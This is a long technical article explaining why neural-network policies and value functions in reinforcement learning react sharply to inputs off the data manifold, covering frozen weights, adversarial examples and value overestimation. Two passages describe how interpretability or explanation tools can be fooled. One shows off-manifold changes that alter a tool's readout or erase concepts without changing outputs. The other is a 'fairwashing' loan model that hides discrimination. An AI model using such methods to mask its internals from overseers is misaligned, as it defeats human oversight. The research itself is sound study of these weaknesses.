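# Out-of-manifold sensitivity of neural network policies and value functions in reinforcement learning

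## Policies, value functions and the data manifold

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to reward. In most current systems, neural networks choose the actions, and they learn only from situations that the agent, or whoever collected its data, has encountered. A network still produces an output for any list of numbers of the right length. Out-of-manifold sensitivity is the tendency of a network's output to change sharply when an input moves away from the thin region of input space that the training data occupy. A slightly wrong sensor reading may then lead to a senseless action or a large, false estimate of future reward.

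### A walking robot

*Walker2D* is a simulated robot in Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments. It has a torso, two legs and six hinges, and moves only in a vertical plane. Every 0.008 seconds the agent receives 17 readings: the height and tilt of the torso, the six joint angles, and nine velocities. It responds with an action, which consists of six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the hinges.

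The state is the robot's full condition at a given moment, and the observation is what the agent receives. Here the two are nearly the same, since the observation omits only the robot's distance along the track. On a real robot with a camera and worn sensors, they can differ considerably.

The robot's reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian, and otherwise after 1,000 steps. The return from a given step onward is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

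The policy, π, is the network that maps an observation to an action. The critic, or Q-function, is a second network that takes a state s and an action a (23 numbers in all for the walker) and estimates the return if the robot applies action a and then follows the policy.

To train the critic, the agent stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s′) of state, action, reward and next state. The store is the replay buffer, and it mixes records from many earlier versions of the policy. Waiting for the whole return would be slow, so the algorithm sets the critic a target after a single step:

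y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

It then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and y. The target contains another of the critic's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The policy learns from the critic. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a common algorithm for continuous actions, each update shifts the policy's action in the direction that increases Q fastest.

The current policy chooses the action π(s′) in the target, and the buffer may contain nothing similar. If the critic overrates that action, the error passes into the target and inflates other value estimates. An agent that still interacts with the environment will eventually try the action and discover that it was overrated. Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction because the agent learns from a fixed dataset with no further interaction. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement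 Learning* (2025) lists unstable value estimates among the hazards of actions outside the dataset.

### A curve in a plane

Suppose one of the robot's joints reported its angle θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. Every reading is then a point on a circle of radius 1 in the plane. The plane has two dimensions, but the angle alone determines the reading, so the circle is a manifold of intrinsic dimension one inside an ambient space of dimension two. More generally, a set of points in d-dimensional space is a smooth manifold of dimension m if, around each of its points, a smooth map with a smooth inverse flattens a small patch onto a piece of ordinary m-dimensional space.

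The data manifold is the surface on or near which the training inputs lie. According to the manifold hypothesis, most high-dimensional real-world data lie near a surface of far lower dimension than the space around it. For example, filling in an image's pixels at random almost always produces visual noise rather than a photograph. There are mechanical reasons to expect the walker's 17 readings to lie near such a surface too. While a foot is flat on the ground, the joint angles and the torso's tilt determine the torso's height. A steady gait also repeats, so how far the robot is through its stride determines most of the readings.

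At any point on the circle, the tangent direction runs along the curve, and a small step in that direction corresponds to turning the joint slightly. The normal direction runs along the radius, and a step in that direction gives a pair such as (1.1, 0), which no joint angle produces. An m-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space has m independent tangent directions and d − m independent normal directions at each point.

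Sensitivity is the change in a network's output per unit of input change in a chosen direction. For a network f, an input x and a direction v of length 1, it is

‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

for a small step ε. It can differ enormously between tangent and normal directions, and the training data need not reveal this. Take the two functions f(x, y) = x and g(x, y) = x + 50(x² + y² − 1). On the circle the bracket is zero, so f and g agree at every joint angle and no quantity of perfect readings could tell them apart. At the point (1, 0) both have a tangent sensitivity of 0. Their normal sensitivities are 1 and 101. If a calibration error turns the reading into (1.02, 0), f returns 1.02 and g returns 3.04.

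Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for language models in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. They study an interpretability tool that relies on a model's average derivatives, and show that, under mild conditions, changing the model in off-manifold directions can change the tool's readout arbitrarily without changing the model's behaviour on its data. They also trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the readout without changing the model's outputs.

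The walker's readings mix metres, radians and velocities, so the length of a step in observation space, and even which directions count as perpendicular, depends on how the readings are scaled. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the scaling is reported with it. A common choice is to divide each reading by its standard deviation.

### Off-manifold, out-of-distribution, adversarial

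The terms "off-manifold", "out-of-distribution" and "adversarial" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. An off-manifold input lies away from the data manifold, whether or not the environment could produce it. An out-of-distribution input is improbable under the training distribution. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by searching for the largest effect on the output.

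The circle shows the difference between out-of-distribution and off-manifold points. If the training data cover joint angles from 0° to 90°, a reading at 200° is out-of-distribution but still lies on the circle. The pair (1.1, 0) is off the circle, though it is close to readings in the training data. If the data had no noise, every off-manifold point would have probability zero and so would also be out-of-distribution, but some out-of-distribution points would still lie on the manifold.

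The clearest evidence on whether adversarial inputs lie off the manifold comes from image classifiers. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of letters by known transformations, so they knew the true manifold. They then searched for small changes that made a classifier err. The nearest point on the manifold to each altered image was almost always the original image, so the changes were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. When they restricted the search to the manifold, they still found errors, though with more difficulty, and the changes looked like real changes to the letter. Adversarial inputs therefore tend to be off the manifold but need not be. A broken sensor can also push an input off the manifold without an adversary.

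Observations missing from the training data also differ in whether the environment can produce them. A walker that has only walked forward may never have toppled backwards, but some sequence of torques would topple it. That state is reachable, so it has a best action and a true return that the agent could learn from more experience. In contrast, no state produces an observation with a torso height of 0.9 metres and the tilt and all the joint angles at zero. The robot begins each episode standing straight with its torso at about 1.25 metres, so this observation would put its feet roughly a third of a metre under the floor. There is no true return to learn for it, and the most we can want from the network is an output close to the one it gives for a nearby real posture.

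Impossible observations can be hard to detect because checking each sensor separately may reveal nothing wrong. One of the simulated sensor faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) shuffles the values of selected readings across time. Each reading keeps its own distribution, but a height from one moment is now paired with a velocity from another. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives an everyday example, in which shuffling the columns of a table about people produces records of retired children. A delayed sensor causes the opposite problem, because an observation from ten steps ago is a real state on the manifold but no longer the current one.

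Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, make a related distinction between sensory anomalies, which change the observation but not the environment's dynamics, and semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics, for instance by altering gravity. Roughly, sensory anomalies can produce observations that match no state, while semantic anomalies lead the agent into real states it has not encountered. The delayed sensor is an exception.

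Observations are the most obvious inputs that can leave the manifold, and both the policy and the critic receive them. The critic also receives actions. If a deterministic policy filled the buffer, each stored action would be a function of its state, so the stored state-action pairs would lie on a surface with no more dimensions than the set of states. Random exploration spreads the pairs somewhat around this surface. Changing the action while holding the state fixed moves a pair off the surface, but the robot could still apply any torques within the permitted range. Unlike a scrambled observation, the new pair therefore has a true return, and the critic's error is well defined. The last kind of input is the latent state of a world model, a learned network that predicts what happens next. Many such models compress an observation into a list of numbers and predict each list from the previous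 one. After several predictions, the list may not correspond to any observation.

### Are the data really low-dimensional?

Researchers assumed for years that an agent's states lie near a low-dimensional manifold, largely because methods that relied on the assumption worked. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) proved a version of it in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*. They consider the states that an agent reaches within a short time from a fixed starting state, under the policies that training produces from random initial weights. If the action has k components, those states concentrate near a manifold of at most 2k + 1 dimensions, however many dimensions the state has. The probability of finding a state away from the manifold falls exponentially with distance.

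The figure of 2k + 1 comes from following the motion over a short time t. To first order, each action component pushes the state in its own direction, which gives k directions. To second order, the pushes change as the state moves, and on average this adds at most k more. The drift, which is the motion with no torque, traces a single curved path and adds one. The count omits terms of order t³. Tiwari and colleagues suggest, informally, that also pooling states over training would raise the figure to 2k + 3.

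The assumptions are strong. Time is continuous, transitions are deterministic, and the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The policy is a two-layer network of unlimited width whose output is linear in its trainable weights, and its learning rate shrinks as the width grows. Its updates use the true gradient of the Q-function, which no agent has in practice. Tiwari and colleagues tested the linear approximation on a simulated cheetah and found that its returns matched those of an ordinary two-layer network at widths above about 32,000 units, far wider than the 400- and 300-unit layers of the original DDPG networks.

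The measurements therefore matter at least as much as the proof. Tiwari and colleagues trained DDPG agents with one-hidden-layer networks on four tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for the walker. They sampled states from the trained agents' runs and estimated the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each state and its two nearest neighbours. The method uses the fact that volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for about half of all points. In m dimensions the share is about 1 in 2ᵐ, which is roughly one in a thousand for ten dimensions. The distribution of the ratio between the two distances therefore gives an estimate of m, which need not be a whole number. In all four tasks the estimate was below 2k + 1 and far below the number of readings.

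For a robot with six torques and 17 readings the bound is 13, which is not much of a squeeze. Measured values are lower. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports estimates for expert demonstrations in four MuJoCo tasks, with 20,000 states in each:

| Task | Readings | Action components (k) | Estimated dimension | k + 1 | 2k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
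| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 3.98 | 3 | 5 |
| Reacher | 11 | 2 | 3.65 | 3 | 5 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 4.35 | 4 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 6.58 | 7 | 13 |

The k + 1 column shows an earlier, stronger bound. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023) gives k + 1 as the maximum dimension of the whole set of states that smooth policies can attain. Three of the four estimates exceed this limit, while all four fall within the looser 2025 bound. That agreement is limited evidence for the 2025 theorem, which covers short stretches from one starting state, because these datasets pool states from whole demonstrations. The datasets support the general picture better than they support the exact formula.

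The low dimension can come from the agent's policies as well as from physics. Tiwari and colleagues also built a toy system with one action component and between 3 and 10 state variables, in which a controller free to vary its action over time can reach every state. They ran 1,000 random policies from the linearised family and collected 500,000 states. The estimated dimension stayed below 3 however many variables the system had. In such a system the agent could reach every off-manifold state, but its policies keep it from doing so.

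They also tried to exploit the structure by replacing one layer in both the policy and the critic of the soft actor-critic algorithm with a layer that favours sparse representations. On two tasks with a simulated dog, the ordinary networks failed to learn and the modified ones did far better, though training speed fell by roughly a quarter. This fits the manifold account, but a sparse layer might help for other reasons.

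### Limits of the picture

Sensor noise displaces readings in every direction, so the data form a layer around the manifold and look fully 17-dimensional at distances smaller than the noise. Tiwari and colleagues proposed in 2023 to treat each observation as lying at a normally distributed distance from the manifold, but the 2025 theorem does not cover random transitions. The noise helps by giving the network some training in the directions normal to the manifold, out to about the thickness of the layer. It therefore makes sense to call an input off-manifold only when its displacement is large compared with that thickness.

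Nobody knows the exact shape of the data manifold, either. A common way to estimate its tangent directions at a point is to fit a flat patch through the point's nearest neighbours. Mackey and colleagues tried this in a small network whose true geometry they knew and got a noisy estimate, because some of the neighbours belonged to a different sheet of the manifold. A walking robot's data probably also have separate sheets for having one foot, both feet or neither foot on the ground, with velocities that jump at each impact. The manifold may actually be a collection of pieces with different dimensions.

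The data also change as the policy learns. In a walking task, early policies fall over and later ones stride, so a posture that was missing from the critic's data at the start can become common, and a common one can disappear once the buffer discards its oldest records. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed while the policy keeps changing. The policy's preferred actions can drift further from the recorded ones, and no new data are collected to correct the critic.

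## Why trained networks react to directions missing from their data

The functions f and g agreed at every point of the joint-angle circle, yet g was about a hundred times as sensitive as f in the normal direction. Functions can agree on the data and differ off it in this way on any smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves this by strengthening the extension lemma, a standard result in geometry. Given any smooth function on the manifold and a choice of slopes in the normal directions at every point, there is a smooth function on the whole space with those values and normal slopes on the manifold, as long as the chosen slopes are themselves the gradient of some function.

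Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women), income and tax paid. The score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, which discriminates against women. Every applicant pays 40% tax, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for all of them, and the bank can add a thousand times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The slopes for gender, income and tax are then 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, so a tool that ranks inputs by the size of their slopes puts gender last. Anders and colleagues were concerned that such a change hides the discrimination, but it also makes the model sensitive to small errors in its inputs. An error of 0.01 in the tax figure moves the score by 10, while the gap between a man and a woman with the same income is only 1.8.

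The lemma guarantees only that both of the bank's models exist, so gradient descent might still reliably find the gentler one. Mackey and colleagues point out that a network's limited capacity and the regularising effect of training narrow the choice. In the language models they tested, the slopes normal to the data carried much of the information that their interpretability tool used. To find out which slopes remain after training, we have to study the training process.

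### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, did this for a small network whose data lie in a flat subspace. For a concrete case, suppose a robot has 100 readings, of which 80 are contact forces. During training the robot never touches an obstacle, so these 80 stay at zero and the data occupy a subspace of 20 dimensions. In general, the input has d dimensions and the data lack ℓ of them. Here d = 100 and ℓ = 80. The network learns to predict whether the robot is about to fall, with a positive output for yes and a negative one for no. Its output is

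N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ max(0, wₘ·x)

Each of the m hidden units computes a weighted sum wᵢ·x of the readings and replaces it with zero if it is negative (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). A unit is active at x if its sum is positive. The weights in wᵢ start as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed during training.

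For a training input x, the derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx if the unit is active and zero otherwise. Gradient descent multiplies this by a single number, which depends on the loss and the label, and adds the result to wᵢ, so every update is a multiple of x. Because x is zero in the 80 contact positions, the update is too, and the weights on the contact forces keep their random initial values however long training lasts. If the subspace is tilted, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it, ŵᵢ, keeps its initial value for the same reason.

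Now take an input from the data and let the contact forces depart from zero. The slope of the output in these directions is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active units. On the data the ŵᵢ contribute nothing to any unit's sum, so they have no influence on which units end up active. If k units are active, the slope is a sum of k independent random vectors. Each of its ℓ entries has variance k/(md), and its squared length is about kℓ/(md). With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the squared length is at least half of that, which gives the theorem:

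length of the perpendicular gradient ≥ √(kℓ / (2md))

If half of the robot's hidden units are active, the bound is √(0.5 × 80 / 200), or about 0.45, and it holds with probability above 99%. The typical length is about 0.63.

That slope is for the steepest direction. A force of one unit on a single sensor typically changes the output by only 0.07, and a random pattern of plus and minus one on all 80 sensors changes it by about 0.6. Choosing the signs to do the most damage changes it by about 4.5, assuming the slope stays constant over that distance. The logistic loss that Melamed and colleagues use has almost no gradient once a correct output reaches 5, so a change of 4.5 could nearly cancel a confident prediction. Random noise is much less harmful than a perturbation found by search, although both act on the same untrained weights.

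A steep slope alone does not guarantee that the output changes sign, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a single direction perpendicular to the data can flip the output's sign for any input in the subspace; only the size of the step depends on the input. Unlike the bound on the slope, this proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), a condition they attribute to their method of proof. The robot's 80 missing dimensions are too few even for two hidden units, and 256 units would need about 190,000.

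The calculation also suggests two remedies. The first is to start with smaller weights, because the perpendicular slope is proportional to their initial standard deviation β. With the same high probability, the slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m). The usual choice, β = 1/√d, limits the robot's slope to 0.89, and starting with weights about 14 times smaller limits it to 0.06. The second is L2 regularisation, which adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss and so multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. Training on the data offsets this shrinkage only within the subspace. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the perpendicular weights fall to 37% of their initial size after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000.

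Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on networks that the proof doesn't cover. They trained all the layers of a 100-unit network on seven points along a line in a plane. The decision boundary, where the output changes sign, ended up close to the line. It ended up much further away when they divided the initial weights by three or added the L2 penalty, and a five-layer network behaved the same way. They also trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits, projected from 784 dimensions onto 32. With smaller initial weights in the first layer, attacks perpendicular to the data subspace needed larger perturbations, but attacks within it were almost unaffected.

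The theorem assumes flat data, two layers, a fixed output layer, logistic loss and plain gradient descent, on the full dataset or in random batches. Flatness is the hardest assumption to drop. On the joint-angle circle, the normal direction at a reading x is the direction of x, so each update from that reading changes the weights along the normal. A curved manifold can span every dimension of the input space, so training can change the weights in any direction, even though no data point determines the network's slope perpendicular to the manifold at that point. This may be why Mackey and colleagues found useful information in the normal slopes of language models. Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds an open problem. For the walker, their proof covers only exact linear relations, such as a duplicated sensor or a reading that is always zero.

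### From a classifier to a critic

The weights stay frozen under fewer assumptions than the bound requires. The loss affects only the number that multiplies x in an update, so squared error against a bootstrapped target leaves the same weights unchanged as logistic loss does, even if the target changes at every step. Training the output layer or adding more layers also changes only that number. Under plain gradient descent, a critic's first-layer weights therefore keep their initial values in every direction orthogonal to all its stored state-action pairs.

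Suppose the walker's buffer came from a policy that computes each torque as a fixed weighted sum of the readings, with no exploration noise. The stored state-action pairs then lie in a subspace with at most 17 dimensions out of 23. Replacing a recorded action with any other moves the pair off this subspace, so the critic's ranking of the alternatives would depend partly on its random initial weights. With only six missing dimensions, though, the theorem's guarantee is weak. If half the units are active, it guarantees only that the slope is at least 0.26 with probability at least 31%.

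The size of the slope is also harder to predict in a critic. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, returns approach 100, and the output weights usually have to grow to produce such values. As they grow, they amplify the frozen weights behind them. Bootstrapping causes a further complication. If the action π(s′) in the target lies outside the subspace, the target itself depends on the frozen weights. Their random values then influence what the critic learns on its data, and the independence that the proof relies on is lost. (An update at one pair also shifts the critic's values at others, which can make errors grow under bootstrapping whether or not any weights are frozen.)

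A critic outputs values rather than labels, so the result about changing a classifier's answer does not apply to it directly. A false slope in the critic does harm by changing which action has the highest value. Differences in value between actions at one state are often far smaller than the values themselves, so a slope that seems negligible compared with a return of 100 can still change which action is chosen.

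Most reinforcement learning code also replaces plain gradient descent with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. In the bank's data, the gradients for the income and tax weights always have the ratio 1 to 0.4, but Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so part of that change is perpendicular to the data. If a reading is always zero, the gradient for its weight is also zero, and Adam doesn't change the weight. Frozen weights are therefore still a concern for sensors that always read zero in training, but less clearly for readings that only obey a linear relation.

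Changing the perpendicular weights during training does not necessarily make them smaller. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a constructed problem in which plain gradient descent finds a more robust solution than adaptive methods do. According to *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023), models trained with the two kinds of method differ much more in robustness than in accuracy.

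### Other explanations of adversarial inputs

Frozen weights don't explain why a perturbation designed for one network often works on another. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) extended the theorem to two networks trained on the same data from different initial weights. The two networks' perpendicular gradients are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of order 1/√ℓ, or about 0.1 for the robot. A perturbation built from one network's frozen weights should therefore have little effect on the other. If it does transfer, the cause is probably something the networks share, and the most obvious candidate is the data.

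Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that images contain faint patterns that people ignore but that predict the label. They argued that a network learns to use these patterns and that a small perturbation can reverse them. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes their key experiment in a simplified form with photographs of cats and guacamole. The researchers altered each photograph slightly so that a trained network put it in the other class. They then trained a new network on only the altered photographs, with the wrong labels, so that everything resembling a cat was labelled "guacamole". The new network still recognised a large share of the cats in ordinary photographs as cats.

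This is difficult to explain with frozen weights alone. If the perturbations had reflected only the first network's initial weights, the second network would have found nothing similar to use in ordinary photographs, and their visible content would have led it to the wrong answer. The perturbations must have carried some information that is also present in real images, as Ilyas and colleagues argue.

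Shamir and colleagues prefer a geometric explanation. They propose that early training pulls the decision boundary close to the whole data manifold, and that later training presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other. The dimples can be shallow if the slopes perpendicular to the manifold are steep, and they think this is why training produces steep slopes. To test the idea, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The average distance from test images to the boundary was already small at the start, fell quickly during the first few passes through the data, and then fluctuated without falling further.

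Their attacks on image classifiers give stronger evidence for steep perpendicular slopes. They approximated the image manifold with a network that compresses and reconstructs images, then restricted each attack to directions along the manifold or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed much smaller changes than attacks along the manifold, and only slightly larger ones than unrestricted attacks. The perpendicular changes looked like noise, while attacks along the manifold made visible edits, such as reshaping an aeroplane's wings to turn it into a bird. Although the manifold was only approximate, the result suggests that steep perpendicular slopes also occur when the data isn't flat.

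Melamed worked on both the dimple model, in which training creates the slopes, and the 2023 proof, in which they are left over from initialisation. The experiments with smaller initial weights support the second explanation, at least for small networks on flat data, because training did not rebuild the slopes. A leftover slope can also explain a boundary close to the data, since the distance to the boundary is roughly the output divided by the slope.

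The dimple model's explanation of the relabelling experiment is less convincing. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the altered cats lie below the original manifold and the altered guacamoles above it, and that the second network learns nearly the same dimpled boundary as the first. However, a flat boundary halfway between the two groups would separate them by a wider margin and would not determine the class of the original photographs. Shamir and colleagues regard their account as compatible with the one based on fragile patterns, and list transfer between networks as their main open problem.

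Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how much of the input space a classifier confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident in, say, "cat". They then measured the spread of the resulting images with the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions with substantial variance. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for these noise-like images, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Estimating the dimension from nearest-neighbour distances, as Tiwari and colleagues did for robot states, gave at least 500 for the noise-like images and about 20 for the photographs.

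They reasoned that if the "cat" region fills so much of the space, every image of a dog must lie close to it. They tested this on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and random images lay further from their confident regions. Even in these networks, most generated images looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for the classes with the lowest ratios in the most robust networks.

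These figures show how readily an ordinary classifier gives confident answers to inputs unlike anything in its data, but they are weaker evidence about why it does so. If confidence varies continuously, any image in the "cat" region can change slightly in any direction and stay there, so the region has all 3,072 dimensions in every network. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread within it. Each search begins at random noise and stops as soon as confidence passes 90%, so when the region is close by, the samples remain almost as spread out as the noise. A high ratio and a short distance are therefore partly the same observation. The correlation across networks also doesn't show whether a smaller region makes a network robust or robust training shrinks the region as a side effect.

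Missing directions cannot be the whole explanation, because Stutz, Hein and Schiele also found errors on the manifold itself. Most plausibly, untrained directions make a network's output change sharply close to its data, while fragile patterns in the data account for much of the transfer between networks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of inputs. A policy that takes camera images as input closely resembles these classifiers, but the walker has only 17 readings, so small slopes can add up across far fewer missing directions.

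### Far from the data

A joint angle given in degrees instead of radians is 57 times too large. At such distances, the slope close to the data no longer reliably predicts the network's output. As an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, the design of a ReLU network ensures that each unit eventually stays either active or inactive, and the output then becomes a linear function of the distance. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin, for two-layer networks trained with squared loss in the limit of infinite width and very small training steps. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the outputs beyond the training range with an R² above 0.99.

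Linear growth has no upper limit, so a ReLU critic can predict values far larger than any possible return. It also gets curved relationships wrong at moderate distances from the data. For example, the walker's torque penalty is proportional to the square of each torque. If the data contain torques only up to 0.5 and the critic continues in a straight line from there, it underestimates the penalty for larger torques, predicting 0.75 units at full torque instead of 1.

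A network can extrapolate even a linear function wrongly if its training data do not vary in enough directions. Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear functions and found small errors outside the training range when the training inputs covered all directions around the origin. The errors were much larger when one input coordinate stayed constant during training. That constant coordinate is like the robot's silent contact sensors, although Xu and colleagues tested on inputs far from the training data.

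*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the opposite behaviour. The researchers trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For squared error, that is the average of the training targets.

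Kang and colleagues tested a task that resembles a critic's. The network predicts the reward for each possible answer, which is 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class earns −3.5 on average. A network that falls back on these averages when the input is unfamiliar therefore abstains, and they found that this simple approach worked surprisingly well.

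They traced the drift to the way signals pass through the layers. Training inputs produce internal signals that line up with the few directions that the next layer's weights respond to strongly. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer, and the network's biases (its constant terms) determine most of the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

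The two findings apply to different kinds of departure from the training data. Xu and colleagues made inputs larger, while Kang and colleagues used images whose content changed but whose pixel values stayed within a fixed range. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so the output cannot keep drifting toward a constant as the input is scaled up unless it is already zero. The output should grow roughly linearly when a sensor reports enormous values, but is more likely to be average when a camera shows an unfamiliar room.

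The response also depends on the activation function. Units that use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, stop responding to large inputs, so a network built from them approaches a constant along each line. Many policies use ReLU units inside and a tanh only at the end, to keep torques within their limits. In these policies, linear growth before the tanh would push the torque towards its limit in one direction or the other.

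The drift to an average is a tendency across whole test sets, and individual inputs can be exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial inputs did not follow it. A policy trained to maximise a critic's output searches over actions much as an attacker searches over inputs.

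## How Q-learning inflates values at unseen actions

*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing et al., 2024) calls the policy update an adversarial search for overestimated values. In Q-learning, the critic then trains on the values this search finds, whereas an attack on an image classifier leaves the classifier unchanged.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the critic's error at state-action pairs that its data do not cover, and gave three sources for it. First, the dataset may contain nothing similar to the pair. Second, if the environment is random, the dataset may contain too few of the possible next states to estimate the average over them accurately. Third, the loss weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the critic may fit poorly at pairs that are rare there but common under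 the current policy.

### The maximum selects overestimates

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as the buttons of a video game, it needs no separate policy network. It can compare all the values directly, and the target becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′. The walker's target uses π(s′) instead, but training pushes π(s′) towards the same maximum.

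Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, illustrate the danger with three actions, only one of which appears in the data. Here is a version with numbers:

| Action at s′ | In the data | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | yes | 10 | 10 |
| a₂ | no | 8 | 4 |
| a₃ | no | 9 | 13 |

The critic's errors are 0, −4 and +4, which average to zero, but the maximum still picks a₃ and returns 13, although the best action is worth only 10. If the step into s′ earned a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the target is 13.87 instead of 10.9. Once the critic has fitted this target, it overestimates the previous state by 2.97, the one before it by 2.94, and a state a hundred steps back by 1.1. The data may cover all these states well, but further training only makes the critic fit the wrong targets more closely.

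The bias grows with the number of actions. If all the actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average with three actions and by 2.5 with a hundred. The walker chooses from a continuous range of torques.

A common remedy is Double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), the standard algorithm for short lists of actions. It uses one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it. This works best if the two networks make different errors, but the second is a delayed copy of the first and has learned from the same data. On datasets from Atari video games, Gulcehre and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimated severely, and overestimated more on smaller datasets.

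Gradient search has the same problem. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of using a critic's gradient to improve a trained policy's actions. One method's actions had the highest predicted values but were also the furthest from any action in the dataset, and they did not perform well.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed that these errors can do serious damage when an agent cannot collect its own data. They trained DDPG on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and each time it did much worse than the agent that had supplied the data. When trained on a million steps from an expert, it soon chose actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result for Atari data from a single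 policy. Standard algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and the best performers were those with stable value estimates.

### How an update at one action raises the value of another

The table explains an error of 3, but a diverging critic's value estimates can pass a million. If the critic stored each value in its own cell, a₃ would keep its value of 13 and no earlier state would be overrated by more than 3. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) argue in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* that a network that generalised very little would have inaccurate values at unseen actions but would not necessarily diverge. For values to keep rising, updates at recorded actions must also raise the values of unseen ones.

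The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. Let x stand for a state-action pair, and let u = Q(x) − y be the critic's error there, called the temporal-difference (TD) error. A gradient step on ½u², with the target held fixed, changes the weights by −ηu∇Q(x), where η is the learning rate and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights rather than the inputs. If the step is small, the value at any other pair x′ changes by

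−ηu k(x′, x), where k(x′, x) = ∇Q(x′) · ∇Q(x)

The function k is the kernel. Suppose a critic has a single weight θ and computes Q = θa for a torque a. The gradient of Q with respect to θ is a, so k(a′, a) = a′a. An update that raises the value of torque 0.5 by 1 also raises the value of torque 1 by 2, even if torque 1 never appears in the data.

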